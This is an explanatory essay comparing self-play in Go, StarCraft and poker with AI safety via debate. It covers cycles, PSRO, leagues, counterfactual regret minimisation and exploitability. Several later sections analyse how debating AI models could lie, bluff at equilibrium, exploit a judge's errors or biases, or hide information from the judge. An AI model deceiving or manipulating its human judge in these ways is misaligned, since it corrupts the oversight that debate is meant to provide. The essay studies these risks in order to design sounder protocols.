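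$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between programs is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a transitive game, any program that beats the latest version is also stronger against everybody, so self-play works. In a cyclic game, each program's wins and losses against all possible opponents cancel out, so there is no overall strength to improve.

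Their example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each program is a point on a disc, and its score is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

Suppose each program is a point on a disc and beats every opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. The easiest way to beat the current version is then to move a little clockwise, so self-play keeps circling the disc. It never moves towards the centre, where the optimal program draws with every opponent.

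Real games combine differences in overall strength with cycles of strategies that beat one another. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that these games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of strategies at that level that form cycles. The spinning top is widest at mediocre play and narrows towards the best play, where style matters less relative to skill.

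They also prove that a game contains a cycle of at least $2^n$ strategies if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. The proof constructs strategies that each encode an identification number in their opening moves, read the opponent's number, look up in a table which of the two should win, and play accordingly. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by filling half of the board in a chosen order, so Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The theorem shows that cycles exist in good games, but it doesn't show that a strong program will run into them, because these strategies are weak and nobody would play them on purpose.

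The evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from samples. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 programs for each of several games by varying the depth and random seed of a search, and let them play one another. The shape appeared in all the real games but not in artificial ones such as the disc game. These programs were built for the study, but *JiangJun* (2023) also found a similar shape, including cycles, in human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

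Czarnecki and colleagues offer an explanation for AlphaZero's stability. They argue that search, a well-chosen network or a start from human examples puts a program at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles to get caught in.

Debate very probably has long cycles too. If each debater picks one of $10^{30}$ possible ten-word statements, and the judge could still decide either way afterwards, the same construction gives a cycle of that length. It matters more whether the cycles shrink at high levels of skill. If skilled debaters' persuasive styles keep beating one another, debate is closer to the disc game than to Go. Researchers can look for such cycles by having saved versions from different stages of training debate each other, as Google DeepMind researchers did in a 2026 study.

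### Keeping old opponents

The simplest remedy is to train against a pool of past versions, as AlphaGo did in 2016. If the pool keeps every version and each new version is an exact best response to the whole pool, this is fictitious play, and the average of their strategies converges. In practice, developers keep a limited number of versions, and each new one is only somewhat better.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove a weaker result for limited pools, in a simplified game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. If each new version beats everyone in the pool, training converges as long as the pool is at least as large as the layer it has to leave. In their experiments, small pools kept cycling, while pools above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost every real game. No pool was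 large enough in the disc game. There is no simple way to find the critical size without searching the entire game.

A pool of earlier versions directly addresses the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, because an Alice who regularly meets old liars still needs to know how to expose them. But the pool contains only the lies that earlier versions told, so a new kind of lie may still succeed. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that pools are not guaranteed to prevent bad cycles. The extra burden is moderate, since the developer has to store the old versions and use some of the judge's time on debates against them.

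### Computing whom to train against

A developer can also choose the mix of opponents deliberately. The double oracle algorithm solves the game for a small set of strategies, finds each player's best response to that solution, adds it to the set, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, it might start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the algorithm adds paper. Both players then throw paper at equilibrium, so it adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is an equal mix, and the algorithm stops because no throw beats that mix on average.

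*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. But in the worst case it has to list every strategy first, as it did here. It can easily list the three shapes in rock-paper-scissors, but not all the ways of conducting a debate.

Lanctot and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in an algorithm they call policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

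1. Start with one strategy for each player, for example random play.
2. Let all the strategies play one another and record the average results in a table.
3. From the table, compute how often each player should use each strategy.
4. Train a new network for each player by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn from the other player's mix.
5. Add the new networks to the collection and return to step 2.

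The method is double oracle if step 3 uses an equilibrium of the table, and fictitious play if it mixes all past strategies equally. The double oracle guarantee holds only if step 4 finds true best responses, but reinforcement learning usually finds approximate ones. In a small poker game, PSRO's exploitability at first fell faster than that of a neural version of fictitious play, but it then levelled off, and neural fictitious play ended up closer to equilibrium.

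PSRO produces a collection of networks with instructions for mixing them, so developers must again choose whether to deploy the full mix or a single network. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in a laser-tag video game (which is not zero-sum) by pairing players from separate training runs. Players that had simply learned side by side lost between 34% and 72% of their reward when paired with a player from another run, depending on the map. With a faster, approximate form of PSRO, the full mix lost 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on the three maps. The final network alone lost 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%, which was clearly worse on the first two maps and slightly better on the third.

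Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three forms of PSRO in Colonel Blotto and a variant of Lotto, two games about dividing up limited resources that are full of cycles. The final program from self-play did worst in both. The full set of programs that self-play had produced along the way also did worst in Lotto, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the PSRO methods, so much of self-play's weakness in Blotto came from discarding earlier versions.

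For debate, the main obstacle is how much training and judging PSRO requires. Every round includes a full training run for a language model, which may have to relearn the basics each time. Fifty debaters make 1,225 pairs, so at 100 debates per pair the judge would have to decide 122,500 debates just to fill in the table. Researchers are still trying to make PSRO more efficient, for instance in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

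### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used the most elaborate version of these ideas in AlphaStar, a program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a league with three kinds of player, which all began by imitating human games. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes who plays whom:

- Main agents play against themselves and all past players in the league, and they meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
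- Main exploiters play only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

From time to time each player adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter can then go back to its starting point and look for a different weakness. Main agents have to keep defending against every exploit the league's players have found, including ones that no current player uses.

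*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This is good evidence that a league can produce strong play in a game with many cycles, but not proof of convergence. A theorem by Czarnecki and colleagues supports the design under a demanding condition. If the league contains a complete set of the strategies that balance one another at some level, any newcomer that beats them all must come from a higher level. Exploiters are meant to fill in such a set, but nobody can check whether it is complete.

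Leagues also take a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used a similar league with five learning players, but it generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30.

In a league for debate, an exploiter would be a debater trained only to find lies that the main debater fails to refute. A league with exploiters goes further than a pool of past debaters, because it searches for new lies as well as keeping old ones. It also requires deliberately training a skilled liar, and the exploiter's success depends on the judge as much as the main debater's does.

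### Regret in very large games

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, approach the problem from the theory of regret, and they have debate specifically in mind. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action every time:

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(a, \sigma_2^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2^t)$$

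All 15 rounds of rock-paper-scissors above were draws. Always throwing rock would have earned 1 point in total, so the regret is 1. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average play approaches equilibrium.

Standard methods for keeping regret low need computing time that grows with the number of actions. These methods are infeasible when each action is a sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the players have an optimisation oracle, which finds in a single step the best response to everything the opponent has done so far.

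Even this is not enough by itself. If the oracle returns only exact best responses, an earlier result shows that any efficient method can still have regret on the order of $\sqrt{N}$. Exact best responses are also predictable, and an opponent who knows the rule can win every round. The remedy is a smooth oracle, which adds random noise to the reward of each action before choosing the best one. With such an oracle, an existing method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader has an expected regret on the order of

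$$\sqrt{T \ln N}$$

For $10^{30}$ possible statements, $\ln N$ is only about 69. Ignoring constant factors, the regret after 10,000 debates would be about 830, or 0.08 per debate.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm limits both ordinary regret and internal regret, which measures what a player would have gained by replacing one particular action with another whenever it came up. In each round, the algorithm draws many samples of noise and uses the oracle to find the replacement that would have helped most under each sample. It averages these replacements and plays a strategy that the average leaves unchanged. Both kinds of regret then grow like $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Limiting internal regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary regret is enough for debate, so the older method would be sufficient.

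The result depends mainly on the assumption that a player can find the best possible reply. Finding it among $10^{30}$ statements is the hard part of debating, and no language model is guaranteed to do so. The result again applies to average play over all rounds.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in actual debates. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two copies of GPT-3.5 could read the passage. One argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one, while a third copy judged without seeing the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave the debaters its probability for each answer. The researchers added noise to these probabilities in one version, made the debaters' word choices more random in another, and did both in a third.

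All three versions led to more correct verdicts than the control, and the judge abstained less often. Only the combination's improvement was statistically significant, with $p = 0.045$ in a one-tailed test, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. The experiment also does not test the theory about repeated play, because it involved no training and the debaters therefore could not converge to anything. The result does suggest that some randomness may improve debates between fixed models, perhaps because it makes their arguments more varied.

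### Nearly optimal is not the same as honest

Even a perfect theory of convergence would not tell us how debaters behave when they are close to optimal play but have not reached it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems never reach it exactly. They hope that near-optimal debaters still try to be honest, and sometimes miss an argument but don't intentionally mislead the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument", and they treat the question of how such debaters behave as separate from whether training can find approximately optimal play.

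A debater can have low exploitability and still lie often. Suppose that honest play is optimal, that a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and that two honest debaters are evenly matched. A debater who lies in 2% of debates, and always loses those to the best opponent, has an exploitability of 0.02. So does a debater who lies in every debate, if the best opponent beats it only 51% of the time. By this measure, the two debaters are equally close to optimal play. Low exploitability therefore limits how often a debater lies only if the judge punishes lies heavily and reliably.

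Irving and colleagues expect behaviour near equilibrium to depend critically on the judge and the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with hearing about a flaw. Scoring also matters, because if only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, just as a losing Go player starts a large fight, and a misleading claim may be the best gamble available. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead award points on a scale from −1 to 1, which would penalise gambles that worsen the debater's expected result.

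## What poker adds: hidden information, bluffing and a measure of distance from optimal play

In poker, each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see. This makes the game hard for programs built like AlphaZero, because a position's value depends on which cards each player probably holds, and the best strategy usually involves choosing at random among several moves. Poker is relevant to debate because debaters cannot see each other's computations either. Poker researchers have also worked hard to measure exploitability, or distance from optimal play, including in programs that win tournaments.

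### Bluffing in a three-card game

Harold Kuhn's simplified poker of 1950 is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one more chip. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses 2 chips after a called bet, and 1 chip otherwise.

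A player should always call a bet with the King and never with the Jack. Opening with a bet on the Queen is pointless, because an opponent with the Jack will fold and one with the King will call. The harder decisions are how often to bluff by betting with the Jack and how often to call with the Queen.

Suppose the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King. If a fraction $q$ of the bets are bluffs, calling earns

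$$2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2$$

on average, which equals −1 when $q$ is 1/4. If the first player bluffs more than that, the Queen should always call and the bluffs will lose money. If the first player bluffs less, the Queen should always fold and further bluffs become profitable. So if the first player bets at all in equilibrium, one in four of the bets that a Queen faces is a bluff, and the first player bets three times as often with the King as with the Jack.

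The same reasoning determines how often a player with the Queen calls. A first player with the Jack loses 1 chip by checking. Bluffing loses 2 chips against the King and earns an average of $1 - 3c$ against the Queen, where $c$ is the probability that the player with the Queen calls. The two cards are equally likely, so a bluff earns $(-1-3c)/2$ on average, which equals the −1 from checking when $c$ is 1/3.

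*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on training poker programs to exploit weak opponents, lists all the equilibria. They differ only in a number $\alpha$, which the first player can set anywhere from 0 to 1/3.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets at the start | $\alpha$ | 0 | $3\alpha$ |
| First player calls after checking | 0 | $1/3 + \alpha$ | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
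| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

To find the value of the game, take $\alpha$ = 1/3 and suppose the first player has the Jack and the second has the Queen. The first player bluffs a third of the time. The second player calls a third of those bluffs and folds to the rest. The first player loses 2 chips when called and wins 1 when the second player folds, so bluffing breaks even on average. In the other two thirds of hands, the first player checks and loses 1 chip. The first player's average result for this deal is therefore −2/3 of a chip. The same method gives the averages for the other five deals.

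| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | 1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | 1 |
| King | Queen | 4/3 |

These add up to −1/3, and each deal is equally likely, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Every other $\alpha$ in the range gives the same result.

The first player can avoid opening bluffs by choosing $\alpha$ = 0, but the second player has to bluff with exactly a third of the Jacks in every equilibrium. If the second player stopped bluffing but otherwise followed the table, the first player could fold the Queen to every bet and win 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18. Bluffing with every Jack would let the first player win 1/6 per hand.

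*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) describes these bluffs as deceptive, along with the trap of checking with the King to draw a bet. Kuhn poker, like debate, is a two-player zero-sum game, and its optimal strategies include deception. So if optimal play in debate is honest, the reason must be something particular to debate rather than the game being zero-sum.

### Why a poker position has no value of its own

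A first player who holds the Queen, has checked and now faces a bet will lose 2 chips by calling if the opponent never bluffs, but will break even on average if the opponent bluffs with every Jack. The player sees the same cards and the same pot in both cases, so no single number can describe the position the way AlphaZero's forecast $v$ describes a position in Go.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which describes a program for full-scale poker, explains why choosing a move involves circular reasoning. The right move depends on what the opponent probably holds, which the opponent's earlier moves partly reveal. But what those moves reveal depends on what the opponent thinks the player holds, which in turn depends on how the player plays. A program therefore can't solve the rest of a hand in isolation, whereas a Go program can search forward from the current board.

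Go has an optimal strategy that picks one move in each position, but Kuhn poker has no such strategy. A second player who always bet with the Jack, or never did, would give the opponent something to exploit.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard way to compute a poker equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR computes a strategy for each information set, a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart and must therefore treat with the same strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the Queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. The game has 12 information sets, six for each player.

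Regret, as in the theory of large games, is what a player lost by not having played the best fixed strategy throughout. Computing it directly would mean comparing every possible strategy for the whole game. CFR instead keeps a separate regret for each action $a$ in each information set $I$:

$$R^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^{t}_{-i}(I)\,\big(u_i(\sigma^t_{I\to a}, I) - u_i(\sigma^t, I)\big)$$

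The bracket compares always choosing $a$ at $I$ with following player $i$'s strategy from round $t$. The weight $\pi^{t}_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to $I$ if player $i$ does everything possible to get there. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption about player $i$'s play.

In the first round of Kuhn poker, both players choose at random. When the first player holds the Queen, has checked, and faces a bet, the opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. Calling therefore earns 0 on average, folding earns −1, and choosing at random between them earns −1/2. The regret for each action is what it earns minus what the random choice earns, multiplied by a weight of 1/6, because the first player receives the Queen a third of the time and the opponent bets half the time. This gives a regret of 1/12 for calling and −1/12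 for folding.

The player sets the next strategy by regret matching, which means choosing actions in proportion to their positive regret. Only calling has positive regret, so in the second round the player always calls with the Queen. If the regrets later stood at 0.03 for calling and 0.01 for folding, the player would call three times out of four. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random. At the end, CFR averages each player's strategies at each information set over all rounds, giving more weight to rounds in which the player's own choices were more likely to reach that set.

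Zinkevich and colleagues connect these local regrets to exploitability in three steps. They prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Regret matching then guarantees that the average regret per game satisfies

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta_i\, |\mathcal{I}_i|\, \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best and worst possible result, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the player's number of information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. Finally, if both players' average regret is below $\varepsilon$, neither average strategy has an exploitability above $2\varepsilon$.

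For Kuhn poker, the bound is 4 × 6 × √2/√T, or about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.02 chips would take about 11.5 million rounds. In practice, CFR does much better than the bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it for 2 billion rounds on a simplified form of Texas hold'em with 57 million information sets. The general bound guarantees nothing useful for that game, but the resulting strategy lost only 0.0022 of a bet per hand to the strongest possible opponent within the simplified game.

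Debaters trained by self-play have no such guarantee. CFR stores a number for every action in every information set, so applying it to debate would require separate entries for every possible transcript. A language model has to generalise from the few transcripts it has seen, and an update that improves its reply in one debate may worsen its replies in others.

### How exploitable are strong poker programs?

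Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb on average, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizeable.

Heads-up limit hold'em, which is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a strategy for it with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. They call the game "essentially solved" because nobody could reliably detect so small an error in a lifetime of play. A perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The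 computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant called CFR+, which never lets a regret fall below zero, so the algorithm can return to an action that once looked bad as soon as it proves useful. They found that the current strategies also became hard to exploit, so they didn't compute the average. No theorem guaranteed this result, but it shows that the latest strategy in a zero-sum game doesn't have to keep cycling.

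No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. For years, the leading programs solved a much smaller version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the full game. Nobody could compute how exploitable the resulting strategy was, so researchers compared programs by having them play one another.

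*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents local best response, a way to test poker programs that takes little computation. It has access to the program's strategy, so after every move it can calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the best move on the assumption that nobody will bet again. Since it plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

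| Program | Most that local best response won (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margins in matches among the top three were below 24 mbb. Lisý and Bowling put the exploitability of both, and of every other competition program they tested, above 3,180 mbb. Against its worst opponent, each program would therefore lose more than four times as much as it would by folding every hand. Slumbot also beat Act1 in direct play although it was more exploitable in their test, so winning matches was a poor guide to how close a program was to optimal play.

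However, failing to find a weakness with this test proves little. Lisý and Bowling also built a program that distinguished every hand but knew only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. When local best response used the same four actions, it lost 536 mbb per hand, though a full best response would have won 90. When it could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program was nearly optimal only when its opponent was limited to those four actions. A debater trained only against the kinds of argument its copies make may have the same weakness.

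DeepStack, built by Moravčík and colleagues, avoids translating from a smaller game by solving each situation as it arises. Before every move, it runs CFR on the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. The network takes in the public cards, the pot size and the probability of every hand for both players, and returns a value for each hand either player might hold. A theorem caps DeepStack's exploitability at $k_1\epsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\epsilon$ is a limit on the network's error, $T$ is the number of CFR rounds before each move, and the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the game. The version that played in matches considered only a few bet sizes to save time, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

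DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won by 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Local best response, a method that plays against a program to look for weaknesses, found none in DeepStack and lost to it by at least 350 mbb per hand. The competition programs did much worse on this test. DeepStack's true exploitability remains unknown because the test gives only a lower bound.

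Libratus faced stronger human opponents. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that it beat four leading specialists by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. The program combined a precomputed overall strategy with detailed solutions for the situations that came up. Irving was right in 2019 that algorithms for games like poker are more complicated than those for Go, but his claim that they don't work as well is hard to defend given their results against people.

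Brown and Sandholm's later program Pluribus (2019) beat professionals at six-player tables, where equilibrium play has no comparable guarantee. With three or more players, opponents can hurt one player by helping another, even unintentionally. In some equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings between the other two without losing anything. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still calls that four-card game "far from trivial to analyze". Pluribus is good evidence that self-play and search can produce strong players without a theoretical guarantee, but two-player exploitability doesn't measure how safe its strategy is.

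This counts against a variant of debate that Irving and colleagues consider, which uses a new pair of debaters at each step so that a later Alice has no reason to defend an earlier Alice's mistake. They acknowledge that games with more than two players are harder to solve in theory, and that the most impressive results have come from zero-sum self-play.

### Hidden information in a debate

Limited computing power can hide information from a debater even when it sees the whole transcript. Suppose Alice says a long proof has an error on page 212, and Bob cannot check the page before he must reply. Alice may have found an error or she may be guessing, and Bob hears the same sentence in either case. For him, the two situations form one information set, like a bet that may come from the Jack or the King. With unlimited computing power, he would check the page and know whether it contains an error.

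Developers can unintentionally add more hidden information. If each debater reasons in private text before it speaks, or can search documents that the other has not seen, each has information its opponent can't see, like a poker player's private cards. Showing both debaters the same documents and each other's reasoning text removes part of the problem, but the reasoning text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

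Irving and colleagues propose a remedy that goes further, which is to let the debaters share activations. If Bob's network can read the activations from Alice's earlier turns, the algorithm has to treat them as fixed inputs during training. Otherwise, it could adjust Alice's computation to steer Bob's replies. Sharing activations in effect turns the two debaters into one agent competing against itself, which should make nearly perfect play easier to learn. It would make no difference to debaters with unlimited computing power, who could work everything out anyway.

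Irving and colleagues expect shared activations to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Refuting them may still be hard, which is a serious limitation. Bob may be able to tell that Alice never checked page 212, but the judge does not read activations and hears only an accusation, which Alice can return. The activations only show Bob where to look, so he still has to find something that the judge can verify.

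Sharing Alice's activations with Bob may not reliably expose her lies. Using the same network for both debaters makes it more plausible that Bob can interpret the activations. But training rewards Alice for winning, so if Bob wins by reading her lies in her activations, training could make her more honest or make her activations harder to read. Irving and colleagues propose the idea but do not test it experimentally. Sharing activations also does little about a mistake that neither debater has noticed.

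### When bluffing would pay in a debate

A defender of debate can reply that a poker bluff works only because nobody else can inspect the card, which stays face down if the opponent folds. In the game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, Bob sees the photograph, so he knows when Alice lies about a pixel and can prove it by revealing that pixel. Alice therefore gains nothing by lying.

This is a good reply when both conditions hold, but often at least one fails. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody ever reveals. Neither debater can prove whether it landed heads or tails, so they cannot usefully argue about it. Claims about private conversations, unpublished data or a debater's own confidence can be impossible to prove in the same way.

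A claim can also be checkable but not worth checking. Suppose Alice has real evidence for a point in half of all debates, and Bob can't tell when she does. If she admits that she has none, each side wins half the time. If she claims to have evidence, Bob can use his one remaining statement to challenge her or to make a different point. If he challenges her, a judge who never errs checks the claim, and Bob wins if it is false and loses if it is true. If he makes a different point, he wins a quarter of the time.

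If more than a quarter of Alice's claims were false, Bob would challenge every claim and she would do better to admit the truth. If fewer were false, he would never challenge, and each bluff would win three times in four. At equilibrium, Alice always makes the claim when it is true and bluffs a third of the time when it is false, and Bob challenges a third of her claims. A quarter of her claims are lies, even though the judge is perfect and every claim can be checked. Alice can lie this often because a challenge uses up a statement that Bob could have used for something else.

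The example also suggests two fixes. If Bob had room for both statements and a failed challenge did not count against him, he would challenge every claim and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile. If exposing a lie counted twice as much as an ordinary win, the share of false claims would drop from a quarter to an eighth. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest instructing judges to punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. Neither fix helps when Bob cannot expose the lie.

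Some falsehoods survive even when Bob can check every step. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation that includes random noise, such as a forecast of how a complicated situation will develop. Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Bob cannot point to a false step because no step is false. He could present an equally plausible simulation that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a fair forecast. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for such cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later extended the theory of debate to systems that involve randomness, assuming that the argument can be broken into steps a judge can check.

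## What changes when a judge replaces the rules

In Go and poker, the rules define who won once the players have chosen a scoring convention. In a debate, the judge estimates which side was right and may be wrong. Training uses only the judge's verdict, so a debater who wins by misleading the judge gets the same reward as one who wins by being right.

According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, AlphaZero's training was possible because it is easy to check who won a finished game. Go's rules provide that check, but for tasks described in ordinary language, debate itself has to provide it.

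### Optimal play against the judge

Let $J(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ be the probability that the judge picks Alice when she plays strategy $\sigma_1$ and Bob plays $\sigma_2$. The judge doesn't have to be right about every possible transcript for self-play to reward honesty. It is enough that an honest Alice wins more often than not, whatever Bob says in defence of a wrong answer:

$$\min_{\sigma_2 \in W} J(\sigma_{\text{honest}}, \sigma_2) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

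Here $W$ is the set of strategies in which Bob defends a wrong answer.

The difficulty lies in the judge's worst-case performance, but researchers usually test a judge by measuring average accuracy over a sample of debates. A judge who decides 99% of them correctly may still have one weakness that lets a dishonest debater beat an honest one, and training a debater to win amounts to a search for that weakness. In Go, a surprising way to win is a good move, but in debate it may be judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

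The theory of debate does not remove the problem of mistaken human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, treats human judgement as a black box that can be consulted but not inspected. Classic theorems on how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover fail when the computation includes such a box. The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, the verifier can check the computation if two provers compete, using a fixed number of human judgements however long the full argument is. But this guarantee concerns the answer that people would approve after extremely extensive reflection. If that answer is wrong, even a flawless debate will return it.

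### How quickly a search finds a mistake

Suppose that each false argument has a 1% chance of fooling the judge, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ false arguments succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

Now add an opponent who refutes nine in ten of the arguments that would have succeeded. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance.

| False arguments tried | At least one succeeds, no refutation | At least one succeeds, nine in ten refuted |
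|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The opponent helps a great deal, but only by making the search ten times longer. Self-play in Go used millions of games, so a tenfold increase may not be much protection.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If they aren't, a liar may succeed less often or more often than calculated. Suppose the judge is always fooled on 1% of questions and never errs on the rest. A liar who tries 500 arguments on one question then succeeds 1% of the time, not 99%. But once a false argument has won, training makes similar arguments more likely. If they exploit the same weakness, most of them will win too, so successes may become common even if the first was rare.

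The opponent's refutations may not be independent of the judge's errors either, because a flaw that is hard for the judge to see may also be hard for the opponent. An opponent that refutes 90% of all false arguments might refute only half of those that would fool the judge, and the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds would then be 92%. *When does debate help a weak judge* raises this concern about critics from the same model family as the judge, which might miss the same errors.

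### Why a limited judge might be enough

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei anticipated many worries about the judge, and their replies are stronger than the example suggests. The example has the judge assess a whole argument, but debate is supposed to reduce the argument to a single step, on which errors should be much rarer. For the chance of at least one successful lie in 500 attempts to stay below 5%, the judge could be fooled by only about one false argument in 10,000. That standard is reasonable for someone checking a sum but very demanding for someone reading an essay.

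Irving and colleagues' main reply, which builds on the PSPACE argument, is that above some level of judging skill, only the strength of the debaters should limit debate in practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are above this level, and they list ways to help people reach it. A developer could train judges, give more weight to the better ones, reword the instructions, or avoid questions that people judge badly.

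A developer could also take a majority vote of several judges. If three judges are each fooled 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a false argument wins the vote only about 0.03% of the time. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds then falls from 99% with a single judge to about 14%. The vote helps much less if the judges share a misconception.

The judge may also not need to follow the whole debate, just as a novice can score a Go game by checking that each move is legal and counting at the end. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge understands only three neighbouring statements at a time. The theoretical result still holds under this restriction, though they suspect that real people would judge less reliably this way.

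"AI safety via debate" argues that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate a judge. If statements have to be short, Alice needs several of them, and Bob can win by warning the judge after the first. This works only if Bob notices the attempt, understands it and convinces the judge in time. In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues, a critic asked how anyone could know that this defence covers every human weakness. A judge prone to conspiracy theories, for example, might be vulnerable only on questions about history or current events, where the manipulation looks like an ordinary argument. One of the paper's three authors replied that short sentences help but do not fix the problem.

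### Where the judge may fall short

People often assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. This is a particular problem for debate because each debate follows only one line of argument, and one debater may build a case on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Optimal debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias, which Irving and colleagues say would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. In Go, no player can change the score by appealing to the scorer's beliefs.

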